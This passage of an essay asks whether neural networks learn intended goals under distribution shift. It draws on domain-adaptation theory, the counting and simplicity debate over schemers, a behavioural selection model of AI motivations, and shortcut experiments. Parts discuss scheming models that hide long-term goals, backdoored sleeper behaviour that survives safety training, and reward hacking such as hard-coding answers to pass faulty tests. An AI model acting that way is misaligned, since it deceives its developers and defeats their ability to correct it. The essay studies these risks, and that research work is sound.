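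In Wilson's history, the failed prediction of overfitting came from an intuition that went beyond what the theorems proved, when less familiar theorems already allowed for the opposite result. Its failure is therefore a warning about informal arguments, including the case for schemers.

### The extra term under distribution shift

All these bounds concern $R_P$, the error rate on the distribution that supplied the examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, treats the effect of a new source $Q$ as an extra term:

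$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f).$$

Classical theory bounds the gap between the measured error and $R_P(f)$, but it does not bound $\Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$. Moving the coin is a case of covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. This sounds like a mild shift, since the designers still want what they wanted before.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, found a limit on the error under $Q$ for rules that make yes-or-no decisions. For every rule $h$ in a class $H$,

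$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

Two rules in $H$ may disagree more often under one distribution than under the other. The divergence $d(P,Q)$ is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rate across all pairs of rules in $H$. One can estimate it from unlabeled cases, but this adds a term for sampling error to the bound. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of errors under $P$ and $Q$ that any single rule in $H$ achieves. If $\lambda$ is large, no rule in $H$ has low error under both distributions.

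Suppose $H$ contains only "get the coin" and "go right," and each level involves one decision, whether to run all the way to the right-hand wall. "Go right" always does, while "get the coin" stops early if the coin lies before the wall. The rules always agree in training. If they disagree on half of the new levels, the divergence is $2 \times (0.5 - 0) = 1$. Both rules have zero training error, and $\lambda$ is 0 because "get the coin" is right everywhere, so the bound is $0 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.5$ for both rules. "Go right" reaches this bound because it is wrong on half of the new levels, while "get the coin" makes no errors. The bound can't be lower because it has to hold for both rules, and it doesn't show which of them training will produce.

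Seeing unlabeled examples from the new levels in advance does not by itself guarantee that a learner will have low error there. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies learners that receive labeled examples from the training distribution and unlabeled ones from the new distribution. If only the divergence or only $\lambda$ is small, every such learner fails on some task, even under covariate shift. The proof constructs two tasks that give the learner identical data but have opposite correct answers on the new cases. Whatever rule the learner outputs, its error rates on the two tasks add to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time on one of them.

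Two teams of designers could train agents for the coin game on the same levels, with one team wanting agents that collect coins and the other wanting agents that reach the wall. Every training level gives both teams' agents the same reward, so the two training runs are identical. When the coin moves, any decision that suits one team is wrong for the other. A training method could still produce exactly the agents the first team wants, but only if its inductive bias happened to favor coins over walls.

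### Equal test loss, different behavior

Language models raise the same problem. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position*, a paper on the theory of such models, that good statistical generalization can't explain many of the abilities people value in them. A model's test loss depends only on text that the training distribution can produce, so two models that differ only in how they continue prompts it can't produce have the same test loss, however much data one collects. The paper calls this non-identifiability, because the data do not identify a single best model.

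They tested the idea on a toy language in which every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a comes after a b. The researchers trained a small transformer on such strings, then gave it prompts in which an a already came after a b. In 43.7 percent of cases, it completed the string so that the numbers matched. They also trained two other models with an extra loss term on prompts of this kind, one to discourage matching and one to encourage it. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but they differed widely in how often they kept the numbers equal.

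The discouraged model is a counterpart to the poisoned networks, except that its poison came from outside the training distribution and did not show up in the test loss. It shows that such a model exists, not that ordinary training would produce it. The 43.7 percent is evidence about ordinary training, and it gives some support to both sides. Nothing in the loss rewarded the ordinarily trained model for keeping the numbers equal on those prompts, and an untrained network never did so, which means that inductive bias extended the first rule to them, though the model still failed to keep the numbers equal more than half the time.

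The problem also arises with prompts that are possible but rare. Reizinger and colleagues consider in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They prove that, for long enough prompts, a model can lack this ability and still come arbitrarily close to the test loss of a model that has it. Such long prompts are so rare in the training distribution that errors on them barely affect the test loss.

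### Learners that may decline to answer

Some work from 2025 and 2026 helps a learner detect when it has reached these limits, though the limits remain. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) uses a framework in which the learner sees labeled training examples and an unlabeled test set, and may reject the test set as too different from the training data. If the learner accepts, it must prove that its test error is nearly as low as possible. The paper gives efficient algorithms for networks with one hidden layer, under some conditions on the training distribution. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) also considers learners that abstain on individual test examples instead of rejecting the whole set.

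If the two coin rules were the only options, a learner of the first kind would have to reject a batch in which half the coins had moved. A learner that abstains case by case could play the levels with the coin at the wall and decline the others. Engineers would then know that their training levels had left something undecided, and could add an example to settle it. But they would need to have the new levels already, and the networks with proven guarantees are far simpler than a language model. The theory is also young. According to *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), nobody had shown that earlier versions of the framework for imperfectly learnable data include classical learning as a special case. The paper proposes a new standard of error to close that gap.

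*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) shows that existing bounds become loose, and impossible to estimate from samples, when the inputs that can occur in training and in use do not match. To improve on them, it redefines the size of a shift using optimal transport, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) reports that a bound of this kind was tight in tests on practical and synthetic tasks. Estimating the shift requires samples from the new distribution, so the method can't guarantee behavior in circumstances that nobody has sampled.

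A mismatch between training and use can even help. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that an efficient learner can sometimes learn a class of rules by training on a different distribution from the test distribution, but not by training on the test distribution itself. Similarly, if nearly every level of the coin game in use had the coin at the wall, training on scattered coins would create a distribution shift but teach the intended goal better.

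### How much of the reply is a theorem

The reply's central claim is that a proxy goal is compatible with success on the entire training distribution. No experiment is needed to establish this, because $R_P$ gives no weight to cases that $P$ never produces. The impossibility theorems show that no training method can guarantee success on such cases without some assumption about them.

These results don't predict that networks will learn the wrong goal. A large network can usually represent two rules that agree throughout training and disagree on nearly every case of a new kind. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues is then as vacuous as the classical bound was for addition, because half the divergence is close to 1. The impossibility theorems describe the worst case, and large networks often do well where classical theory offers no worst-case guarantee. Anyone who concludes from these results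 that goals will probably misgeneralize makes the same mistake as the textbooks, which went from "no guarantee" to "will typically generalize poorly."

A held-out test exposes overfitting, and the classical bound shrinks as the number of examples grows. In the coin example, by contrast, the bound stays at 0.5 even after a billion more levels with the coin at the wall. Without an example that distinguishes the rules, the outcome depends on which rule the training method selects, and the theorems don't determine that.

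## What a preference for simple solutions predicts in new situations

The simplicity bias usually used to explain why large networks do not overfit also influences what they do on cases that their training distribution never produces. It should favor the simplest rule that fits the training data, whether that rule is the intended goal or a proxy.

### Counting programs

Belrose and Pope reject only the last step of their parody in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*. Evan Hubinger objects instead to the step before it, which counts functions rather than programs. In his example, a dataset's points lie on a straight line. Only one function is that line, while countless others pass through the points and behave arbitrarily elsewhere. But a great many programs compute the line, since one can pad the shortest such program with comments or idle code. A program that memorizes the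 points is longer, so it leaves less room for padding.

Suppose that every program is a file of $N$ bits and that all files are equally likely. A rule that takes $k$ bits to specify leaves $N-k$ bits free, so the share of files that implement it is about

$$\frac{2^{N-k}}{2^N} = 2^{-k}.$$

Each additional bit needed to specify a rule halves the share of files that encode it. Weighting all files equally therefore steeply favors simple functions, much like a PAC-Bayes prior that favors short descriptions.

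Four-digit addition shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a program that adds takes 1,000 bits, which gives it a share of about $10^{-301}$. A program that reads its answers off random bits can produce any table, but it fits the 992 training problems only if all 992 random answers are right, which has a chance of about one in $10^{4267}$. Among the programs that fit the training data, those that add outnumber the random tables by more than $10^{3965}$ to one. So a count of programs correctly predicts that a learner will do well on held-out problems.

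Belrose and Pope had also pointed out that counting functions predicts that larger networks will generalize worse, whereas wider networks usually generalize better. Hubinger explains this by saying that a larger network can represent algorithms that need more computation, so speed matters less in determining which solution training finds, and simplicity matters more.

### The shortest rule and the intended rule

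A program that adds correctly up to four digits and then outputs nonsense needs an extra instruction for when to stop adding. A preference for short programs therefore predicts correct five-digit sums too, which is a point in Belrose and Pope's favor.

In the coin game, however, the same preference may lead to the wrong rule. "Go right" requires only a single direction, while "get the coin" requires the agent to recognize a coin, locate it and steer toward it. The proxy is therefore simpler, unless the network has to do those things anyway.

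Belrose and Pope offer a second parody, aimed at arguments from simplicity. In it, a network that overfits could output a constant on everything outside its training set, which is very simple behavior, so a preference for simplicity should lead to overfitting. The parody leaves out the bits needed to store the memorized training answers, which far exceed the bits that a constant output saves. A proxy goal such as "go right" needs no stored answers, because the same short rule covers the training levels and every other level, so the argument being parodied does not share this flaw.

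Their other objection is harder to answer. If the language used to describe rules gives short codes to likely rules, calling a rule simple only repeats that it is likely. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes description lengths by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters when rules differ by millions of bits, as adding and memorizing do, but matters a great deal when they differ by five. A network that already has an internal detector for coins might need only a few more bits to pursue them. Similarly, "do what the user asks" may be a short rule for a model that has already learned from vast amounts of text what people usually mean.

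In Hubinger's version of the counting argument, a schemer can have many different goals, which leaves more bits free. Another commenter pointed out that his formal sketch assumed only one non-deceptive objective. There could be many objectives that track reward closely without being long-term, and some of those might be safe enough in practice. Hubinger agreed, but defended the sketch as a simple model that prevents reasoning errors. He said he would be happy to count a real network's parameter settings, but researchers do not understand that space well enough to do it.

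*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), an essay skeptical of counting arguments, prompted a similar exchange. One reader expected that, of all the parameter settings that would make a gigantic network superintelligent, only a vanishing fraction would make it friendly. The author replied that, of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, almost none would give it legs, yet evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs. The author is right that a count made before selection gives little evidence about the result of selection. But animals have legs because legs helped their ancestors, whereas nothing in the coin game's training levels rewards an agent for caring about coins rather than walls.

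### Smooth functions

Nora Belrose does not accept programs as a model of neural networks. She argues that weighting programs by length builds in an exponential preference for short ones, so it is not indifferent. And gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a calculation whose structure, size and running time are fixed in advance, rather than searching over programs of varying length. She said she might agree that a learner using Hubinger's kind of prior would be dangerous, but she took this as a reason not to model real training that way. Hubinger answered that he had used program length only because it is easy to reason about. He said it is badly wrong about networks in some respects, but that his criticism would hold under other formal models too.

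Belrose prefers to start from the functions that an untrained network computes when its parameters are random. For very wide networks, theorists can describe these functions as a Gaussian process. The outputs for two inputs $x$ and $x'$ then have covariance $K(x,x')$, which is usually large when the inputs are similar. Functions drawn this way tend to have low frequency, meaning that their outputs change slowly as their inputs change. She therefore claims that training disfavors a schemer's abrupt switch in behavior.

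Low frequency is a better candidate than program length for the property that training favors, because the bias toward it comes from the mathematics of networks. But this bias does not obviously favor the intended goal. A learner with it gives a new input roughly the output that suited similar inputs in training. A new pit looks like old pits, so the agent jumps, and it does well on held-out levels. A frame with the coin on the left differs by only a few pixels from thousands of training frames, and in nearly all of those the correct move was to go right. An agent pursuing the coin would have to reverse direction because of those few pixels. Taken at face value, a preference for smooth functions explains the agent's success on new levels and also predicts that it will run past the coin.

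The argument is stronger against schemers, but it depends on what counts as a small change in the input. Trained networks develop their own internal measures of similarity, and a language model has to react strongly to a single "not." A real opportunity to seize power might also look very different from anything in training, so even a smooth function could give a different output there. Networks can learn to change their behavior abruptly: Hubinger's group deliberately trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appears, and the behavior survived later safety training. As Alex Turner pointed out, the result is much weaker evidence about whether such behavior would arise without anyone training it in.

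### Byrnes and Davis

Zack M. Davis, a writer on the forum LessWrong, returned to the dispute in a later review of *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*. He disliked much of the essay but rated it +9 because he thought the point of the parody was important. Davis could not see what counting added once the candidates were weighted by simplicity. Counting the losing tickets in a lottery is informative because every ticket has the same chance of winning. But if a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, one can be confident that its bias is near 0.6, even though almost all the possible values are wrong.

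Another participant answered that each count can be multiplied by the relevant probability, and that under every reasonable weighting most of the weight falls on goals other than the ones people want. Davis replied that this argument would rule out too much, since image classifiers and speech synthesizers work, and language models trained on English instruction data follow instructions in other languages. He also cited the coin experiment, in which moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. An astronomical number of strange rules other than "get the coin" would also fit those few episodes, but Davis thought they looked more complicated than the intended rule.

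Steven Byrnes then argued that counting and simplicity are two views of the same thing. If a model's goal is written in its memory as a sentence, counting favors a random goal because far more sentences begin "The goal is" and end in some arbitrary word, such as "AARDVARK" or "ABACUS," than end in "HELPFULNESS." Simplicity also favors a random goal, because "The goal is" is shorter to specify than "The goal is helpfulness," and whatever random bits follow (the free bits in the formula above) become the model's goal. On this account, neither view predicts overfitting, and a preference for simple goals doesn't avoid the counting argument, because "pick a goal at random" is itself a short specification.

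Byrnes's example assumes a model that stores its goal in a separate place and can pursue any goal stored there. The conclusion follows easily for such a model, but much of the disagreement is about whether training produces one. Belrose and Pope argue that this would be inefficient, because a system specialized for its actual tasks doesn't need the machinery to pursue every possible goal.

Byrnes also distinguished a preference for short programs from a preference for fast ones. A deceptive model has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, which takes extra computation. A preference for speed is therefore some evidence against deception, though he thought it might be tiny evidence. Davis replied that he had been assuming that networks favor speed and should have said so. He cut his rating to +1 and said he needed to think more about deceptive policies. His review had already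 warned that the simplest generalization may not be the one people want.

Elsewhere Davis considered a question that matters more here than the rating does, which is whether training is chaotic or regular. If it is chaotic, two runs on the same data could produce wildly different goals. If it is regular, the architecture and data largely determine the outcome. He thinks the evidence favors regularity. For instance, researchers have found continuous paths of low loss between the results of separate training runs, and models trained on different data can end up with interchangeable internal representations. Regularity would make goals easier to study, since what researchers learn from one model would help them understand the next, but it would not ensure that the goals are the intended ones. If "go right" is the simplest rule, regular training will consistently produce agents that go right.

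### A worked example

Bayes' rule separates the effect of an inductive bias from the effect of data. Suppose "go right" and "get the coin" are the only two possible rules and "go right" is five bits shorter. Its prior odds are then $2^5 = 32$ to 1. Each training level multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, the probability of the rewarded behavior under "go right" divided by its probability under "get the coin".

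On an ordinary level both rules lead to the same behavior, so the ratio is 1, and after $n$ such levels the odds are still $32 \times 1^n = 32$. If, allowing for some noise, the rewarded behavior on a level with the coin in the middle has a probability of 90 percent under "get the coin" and 10 percent under "go right," each such level multiplies the odds for "get the coin" by 9.

| Training levels | Odds, "get the coin" to "go right" | Probability of "get the coin" |
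|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 32 | 3% |
| A billion ordinary levels | 1 to 32 | 3% |
| The same, plus one disambiguating level | 9 to 32 | 22% |
| The same, plus two | 81 to 32 | 72% |
| The same, plus three | 729 to 32 | 96% |

Overcoming a much stronger bias would not take many more examples. If "go right" were 20 bits shorter than "get the coin", the prior odds in its favor would be about a million to one, but seven disambiguating levels would be enough to make "get the coin" more probable. The bias therefore decides the outcome if the data contain no such levels, but its influence fades quickly as they are added.

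With more than two rules to choose from, the network could also keep the proxy and memorize the exceptions, as in "go right, except on level 617." Picking out one level among 1,000 takes about 10 bits. If the coin rule is only five bits longer than "go right," then adding even one exception takes more bits than learning the coin rule. If the coin rule is 30 bits longer, "go right" is still shorter with one or two exceptions, equal with three, and longer with four or more. The overfitting precedent supports optimism about goals most directly here, because the tendency that keeps networks from memorizing also keeps them from patching a bad rule with exceptions. A few well-chosen examples can therefore change what a network does on many levels it has never seen, provided that someone supplies them.

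Training is not literally Bayesian updating, and in reinforcement learning the difference can matter because an agent learns from the actions it tries. If it already runs right on every level and never goes near a displaced coin, it never receives the reward that would most clearly favor the rule of going to the coin. It gets only the weaker signal of receiving no reward.

### Beliefs and aims

If training data don't determine a system's goals, they shouldn't determine its beliefs either. David Johnston raised this in the discussion of the essay, asking why a system's model of the world should carry over to new situations when its goals do not. He imagined a model that simulates a physical system and has to represent the state of a region that affected nothing during training but will have effects later. Many values for that state fit the data, and the simplest may be wrong.

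One answer is that experience corrects an agent's false beliefs but not its unintended aims. An agent that mistakes a deep pit for a shallow one falls in, whatever its aim, and if it can learn from the experience, it will judge the next pit better. An agent that runs past the coin to the wall encounters nothing that contradicts its aim. A more intelligent agent would notice its factual errors sooner but would have no more reason to change its aim. Accurate beliefs are also useful for almost any goal, so training on many different tasks repeatedly rewards the same beliefs, while it may reward a different aim in each task.

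Human evolution, the standard example, came up in the same discussion. Belrose and Pope wrote that evolution and gradient descent only need to produce systems that behave the right way in the scenarios they are likely to encounter. A commenter found this remarkable, given that fertility had fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and 1.0 in China. People's ability to understand the world has carried over from the savanna to the modern city well enough to produce contraception, but their behavior no longer serves the reproductive success that evolution selected for. Belrose answered that the modern world is not a relevant scenario for evolution because the environment has changed dramatically. That is true, but such changes are also what worries people about distribution shift. Human evolution is only one case, though, and evolution had no way to add new training cases when behavior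 went wrong.

Whether false beliefs are corrected more readily than wrong aims depends on where the corrections come from. A network whose parameters no longer change can learn from its mistakes only within a single conversation or task. Developers who keep training a system on data from its use can correct its aims too, provided they notice the problem and reward the right behavior. A false belief about something that rarely matters can also go uncorrected for as long as any proxy goal.

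Aims may instead carry over to new situations better than beliefs. A system in a new situation may lack facts that it cannot infer, while a general aim such as following the user's instructions still applies. Davis argues that training on human text helps here, because a network can learn what people value from examples without anyone spelling it out. Such text contains far more examples that rule out misreadings of human preferences than any game designer would think to include. He adds that the advantage shrinks as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly chosen reward can teach the wrong aim.

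The philosopher Jerry Fodor posed a puzzle about a frog that snaps at flies. It would have done equally well by snapping at small black dots, so it is unclear which of the two it is aiming at. Belrose and Pope, who treat a goal as a summary of behavior, answer that there need not be a precise fact about which one it is. If they are right, beliefs and aims are both summaries of what one network does, and there is less reason to expect one to carry over to new situations and the other to fail. We would still have to predict what the frog will do when someone shows it a black dot that isn't a fly. Belrose and Pope list as a major open question which of a system's learned patterns will become more influential in unfamiliar situations.

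### Several motivations, one training record

*The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) separates what training determines about an AI's motivations from what it leaves to inductive bias. The unit of analysis is a "cognitive pattern," a computation inside an AI that influences its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded actions. A pattern is fit to the extent that the behavior it causes gives it more influence over the AI in deployment. To predict an AI's motivations, one asks how fit each possible motivation would be, and then how likely it was to arise for other reasons, which Mallen and Shlegeris call its implicit prior.

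Their main example is a coding agent rewarded for passing test cases and for scoring well with a second model that judges its work. They describe three kinds of motivation that could be maximally fit.

| Motivation | What the AI is after | Why it earns reward in training | Behavior in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence over the deployed system | It aims at what training selects for, or close to it | Probably keeps responding to local incentives |
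| Schemer | A long-term outcome, such as more paperclips | It needs to be selected in order to gain power later | Tries to gain long-term power |
| Kludge | A mixture of narrower aims, such as passing tests and pleasing the judge | The aims add up to high reward on the training tasks | Depends on the mixture |

The table omits the intended motivation because the reward in this example is imperfect. Some test cases contain mistakes, so an agent that passes them anyway earns more reward than one that writes the code its developers wanted. In the coin game the reward is correct, and an agent that gets the coin does as well in training as any other. An imperfect reward therefore makes things worse than the theory of distribution shift alone would suggest, because the training data then favor other goals over the intended one.

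Motivations that produce the same rewarded behavior are equally fit, so which one an AI learns depends on the implicit prior. Mallen and Shlegeris list considerations that point in different directions. A simplicity prior may favor fitness-seekers and schemers, since one general motive can drive good performance everywhere. A counting argument favors schemers over fitness-seekers because so many long-term goals lead to scheming. A speed prior favors fitness-seekers over schemers because they can skip the reasoning about why reward is useful, and it may favor kludges even more. A schemer that does nothing in training but pursue reward might gradually lose its other goal and become a reward-seeker. The intended motivation may also have a high prior if human text and the developers' written specification make it prominent.

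They argue against kludges, or collections of narrow habits, because these do badly whenever training introduces a task for which the AI has no habit yet. A general motive, such as seeking reward, works on the new task at once, so training strengthens it. They compare this with language models, which learn general patterns in text instead of memorizing it because those patterns help in more places. On this reasoning, the same tendency that made the overfitting prediction fail makes a single broad motive more likely, which could be reward-seeking or scheming. They concede that kludges may be enough if developers use only a few reward functions.

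Mallen and Shlegeris do not expect training to necessarily produce the fittest motivation. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the tricks that would have earned more reward, so their behavior stays closer to what they learned in pre-training. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference and recommend thinking of an AI's motivations as a draw from the final probabilities. Developers also select among finished models. For example, they might offer a model high reward for doing something plainly harmful. A reward-seeker would accept and reveal its motivation, but a schemer that wanted to reach deployment would have a reason to decline.

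A bad aim is also hard to distinguish from a false belief under this model. Suppose a well-intentioned coding agent loses reward because it refused to hard-code an answer to pass a faulty test. Training might give it the aim of passing tests by any means, or the belief that its developers prefer hard-coded answers. Agents with either would behave alike until the developers convincingly explained that they did not want hard-coded answers. Then only the agent with the false belief would stop. The example weakens the claim that beliefs carry over well and supports the claim that they are easier to correct.

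A 2026 clarification explained why differences in motivation matter even when behavior in training is identical. Developers often see models exploit flaws in their reward. If a coherent desire for reward causes this, a more capable model with the same desire would have an incentive to find new and more drastic ways of getting it. If the cause is a kludge of habits tuned to the training tasks, the model is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently. The clarification also acknowledged a large omission. Capable systems may reflect on their own motivations and change them, and systems that share memories may pass motivations on to one another, much as people do through culture. Such reflection might be the main influence on what these systems pursue, in which case even an accurate account of training's inductive bias would describe only their starting point.

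## Experiments on shortcuts in image and text classifiers

If a preference for simple rules keeps networks from overfitting and also determines what they do in new situations, experiments should be able to show both effects in the same network. To test this, researchers train a network on data where an easy rule and a harder one give the same answers, check that it does well on held-out cases, and then change the cases so that the easy rule fails. The classic experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and used networks that are small and outdated by today's standards. Newer studies have looked for the same failures in larger networks.

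### A planted easy feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made images by joining a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck. Four standard networks scored 100 percent on held-out images. Replacing the vehicle with one from a randomly chosen test image did not change their accuracy, but replacing the digit in the same way lowered it to chance.

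The digits predicted the class slightly better, since a network trained on the vehicles alone got only 95.4 percent right. To remove that advantage, the researchers also used artificial data in which each example was a list of 50 numbers. The first number was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cutoff separated them. Each of the other 49 numbers also determined the class perfectly, but the classes alternated across five bands of values, so separating them took four cutoffs. Networks of several types used only the first number. When the researchers removed it, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the bands and reached 100 percent accuracy.

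Earlier work had credited simplicity bias with preventing overfitting. In this experiment, the same bias led the networks to a rule that passed the held-out test but failed as soon as the first number stopped predicting the class. This illustrates the reply's central point that good test performance and failure under distribution shift can have the same cause. However, the researchers decided in advance which feature would be simple, and they only conjecture that the shortcuts in real data are usually the simple features.

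In another version, the first number was uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so a rule based on it could be right at most 95 percent of the time. The other 49 numbers, now with seven bands each, still determined the class every time. The networks kept using the first number and scored 94 to 95 percent on the test. They scored between 98.4 and 99.9 percent on the training examples, which the first number alone can't explain, so they must have memorized most of the exceptions even though a perfect rule was available. This is mild overfitting caused by a preference for simplicity. It also weakens the hope that a network will give up a bad rule with a few exceptions because learning a better rule takes fewer bits than memorizing the exceptions.

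### Sentence pairs that defeat word overlap

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. A standard training set for the task, MNLI, has 392,702 pairs. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI were using a shortcut, answering that the second sentence follows whenever all of its words appear in the first. They built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs, to check for this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. The shortcut gives the right answer for half the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest, as when the first sentence is "The judge called the lawyer" and the second is "The lawyer called the judge."

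They tested four models, including BERT, a pre-trained language model that was among the best at this task at the time. The table gives accuracy in percent on MNLI's own test and on the HANS pairs that test the broadest version of the shortcut.

| Model | MNLI test | HANS, shortcut right | HANS, shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA (disregards word order) | 72 | 99 | 1 |
| ESIM (reads words in order) | 77 | 98 | 1 |
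| SPINN (uses grammatical structure) | 67 | 96 | 2 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 16 |

People did not show this imbalance. Three linguists averaged 97 percent accuracy on a sample of HANS. Crowd workers averaged only 76 percent, but they did about equally well whether or not the second sentence followed from the first.

McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs in MNLI's training set that support the shortcut and 261 disambiguating pairs that contradict it. The 261 pairs are less than 0.07 percent of the training set, so a model that gets all such pairs wrong loses almost no accuracy on a held-out test. Three disambiguating levels were enough in the Bayesian example with coins, but a real network has more ways to fit the exceptions. In 133 of the 261 pairs, for instance, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, so a model can fit them by learning a second shortcut about negation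 while keeping the first.

Adding many more counterexamples worked much better. The researchers added 30,000 new pairs of the types in HANS to the original training set, enlarging it by about 8 percent, and retrained BERT. Its accuracy rose to 100 percent in every main category of HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI did not fall.

The researchers then withheld some sentence types from the added data to test whether BERT would generalize to them. BERT got every subject-object swap right without having seen any in the added pairs. But when the only passives in the added data were pairs whose second sentence did not follow from the first, BERT got all the passives wrong where it did follow. When the researchers reversed this, BERT got the other kind wrong. It had apparently learned to give all passives whichever answer the added examples gave them, so disambiguating examples can remove one shortcut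 and introduce another.

### Texture and shape

A photograph of a cat shows both the cat's outline and its fur, so a network could learn to recognize cats from either. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images with conflicting shapes and textures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed these images to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9 percent of the time. The figure for the networks ranged from 17.2 to 42.9 percent, and was 22.1 percent for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier.

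Texture is a good shortcut on ImageNet. A modified ResNet-50 that could analyze only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of an object, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70 percent of the held-out images. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 92.9 percent. Repainting the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, which kept the shapes but made the textures useless, lowered its score to 16.4 percent.

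A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images scored 79 percent on new repainted images and 82.6 percent on ordinary photographs, which it had never trained on. In the cue-conflict test, it classified images by shape 81 percent of the time. The architecture was the same, so the preference for texture came at least partly from the training data.

Later work has cast doubt on whether texture was the right name for the shortcut. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the repainting covered the background as well as the object with texture, and that the supposed textures contained fragments of shape. The human participants also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them toward shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the complaint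 about backgrounds. It reports that just removing the texture behind the object makes networks appear to favor shape more.

Burgert and colleagues degraded one cue at a time instead of putting two cues in conflict. They smoothed away fine texture, or cut each image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. This table shows the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

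| | Texture smoothed | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 76 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 62 |
| CLIP (trained on images with captions) | 95 | 76 |

On this evidence, the older network depended mostly on small pieces of shape. Better training removed much of that dependence without changing the architecture, and CLIP's results came close to people's. Some of the improvement may be an artifact, because modern training methods sometimes cut up images in ways that resemble the test. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still finds that standard image networks favor texture when cues conflict, and that language guidance during training shifts them toward shape. That result relies on the cue-conflict method, so the objections to that method apply here too.

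The general finding, that networks that did well on held-out photographs were using cues people rely on much less, has held up better than the label given to it. But the shortcut was not a fixed property of neural networks, and richer training has brought some of them closer to human vision. This is some evidence for Belrose and Pope's claim that deep learning tends to generalize the way humans want.

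### Changing only the random seed

A starting number called a seed sets the random choices in training, such as the order of examples. If two training runs that differ only in their seed behave differently on new kinds of cases, the data and the training method did not determine that behavior.

For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of the final layer. On held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, they scored from 0 to 66.2 percent, with an average of 19 percent.

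*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later research found separate regions of low loss for the runs that did relatively well on word-overlap pairs and the runs that failed. Zack Davis had cited paths of low loss between training runs as evidence that training is regular. Here, runs that generalized alike ended up in the same region, but which region a run reached depended on chance.

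D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found similar variation in several other fields. They call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. This matches the theoretical point that test loss can't identify a single best model. They distinguish underspecification from cases where a shortcut improves the test score. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions before photographing them, so a network that uses the marks may score higher than one that uses only the skin.

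The researchers trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times with different seeds. Accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points across runs. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, it averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A run's score on the ordinary test did little to predict its score on the pixelated images. The researchers also trained 10 models to detect eye disease from retinal photographs. The models' accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from their training data than on the standard test.

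Seeds do not explain most of the failures, however. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, the 50 networks averaged 25.9 percent with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, so they all did about equally badly. None of the 100 BERT models got more than 14 percent right on the HANS pairs for one of the narrower shortcuts, in which the second sentence is an unbroken string of words from the first. In such cases inductive bias led every model to the same bad rule. Chance mattered most where inductive bias only weakly favored one rule over another.

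Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) still found this effect in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They adapted a speech recognition system built on a language model, using six seeds and 460 hours of clear recordings. Its word error rate varied across seeds by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings of the same kind, but by 8.57 points on a different collection, Common Voice. The run with the lowest error rate on the familiar recordings had the highest on Common Voice. A model four times as large varied by only 2.66 points on Common Voice, though over just three seeds. Training on a larger and more varied set also made accuracy gaps between demographic groups depend less on the seed.

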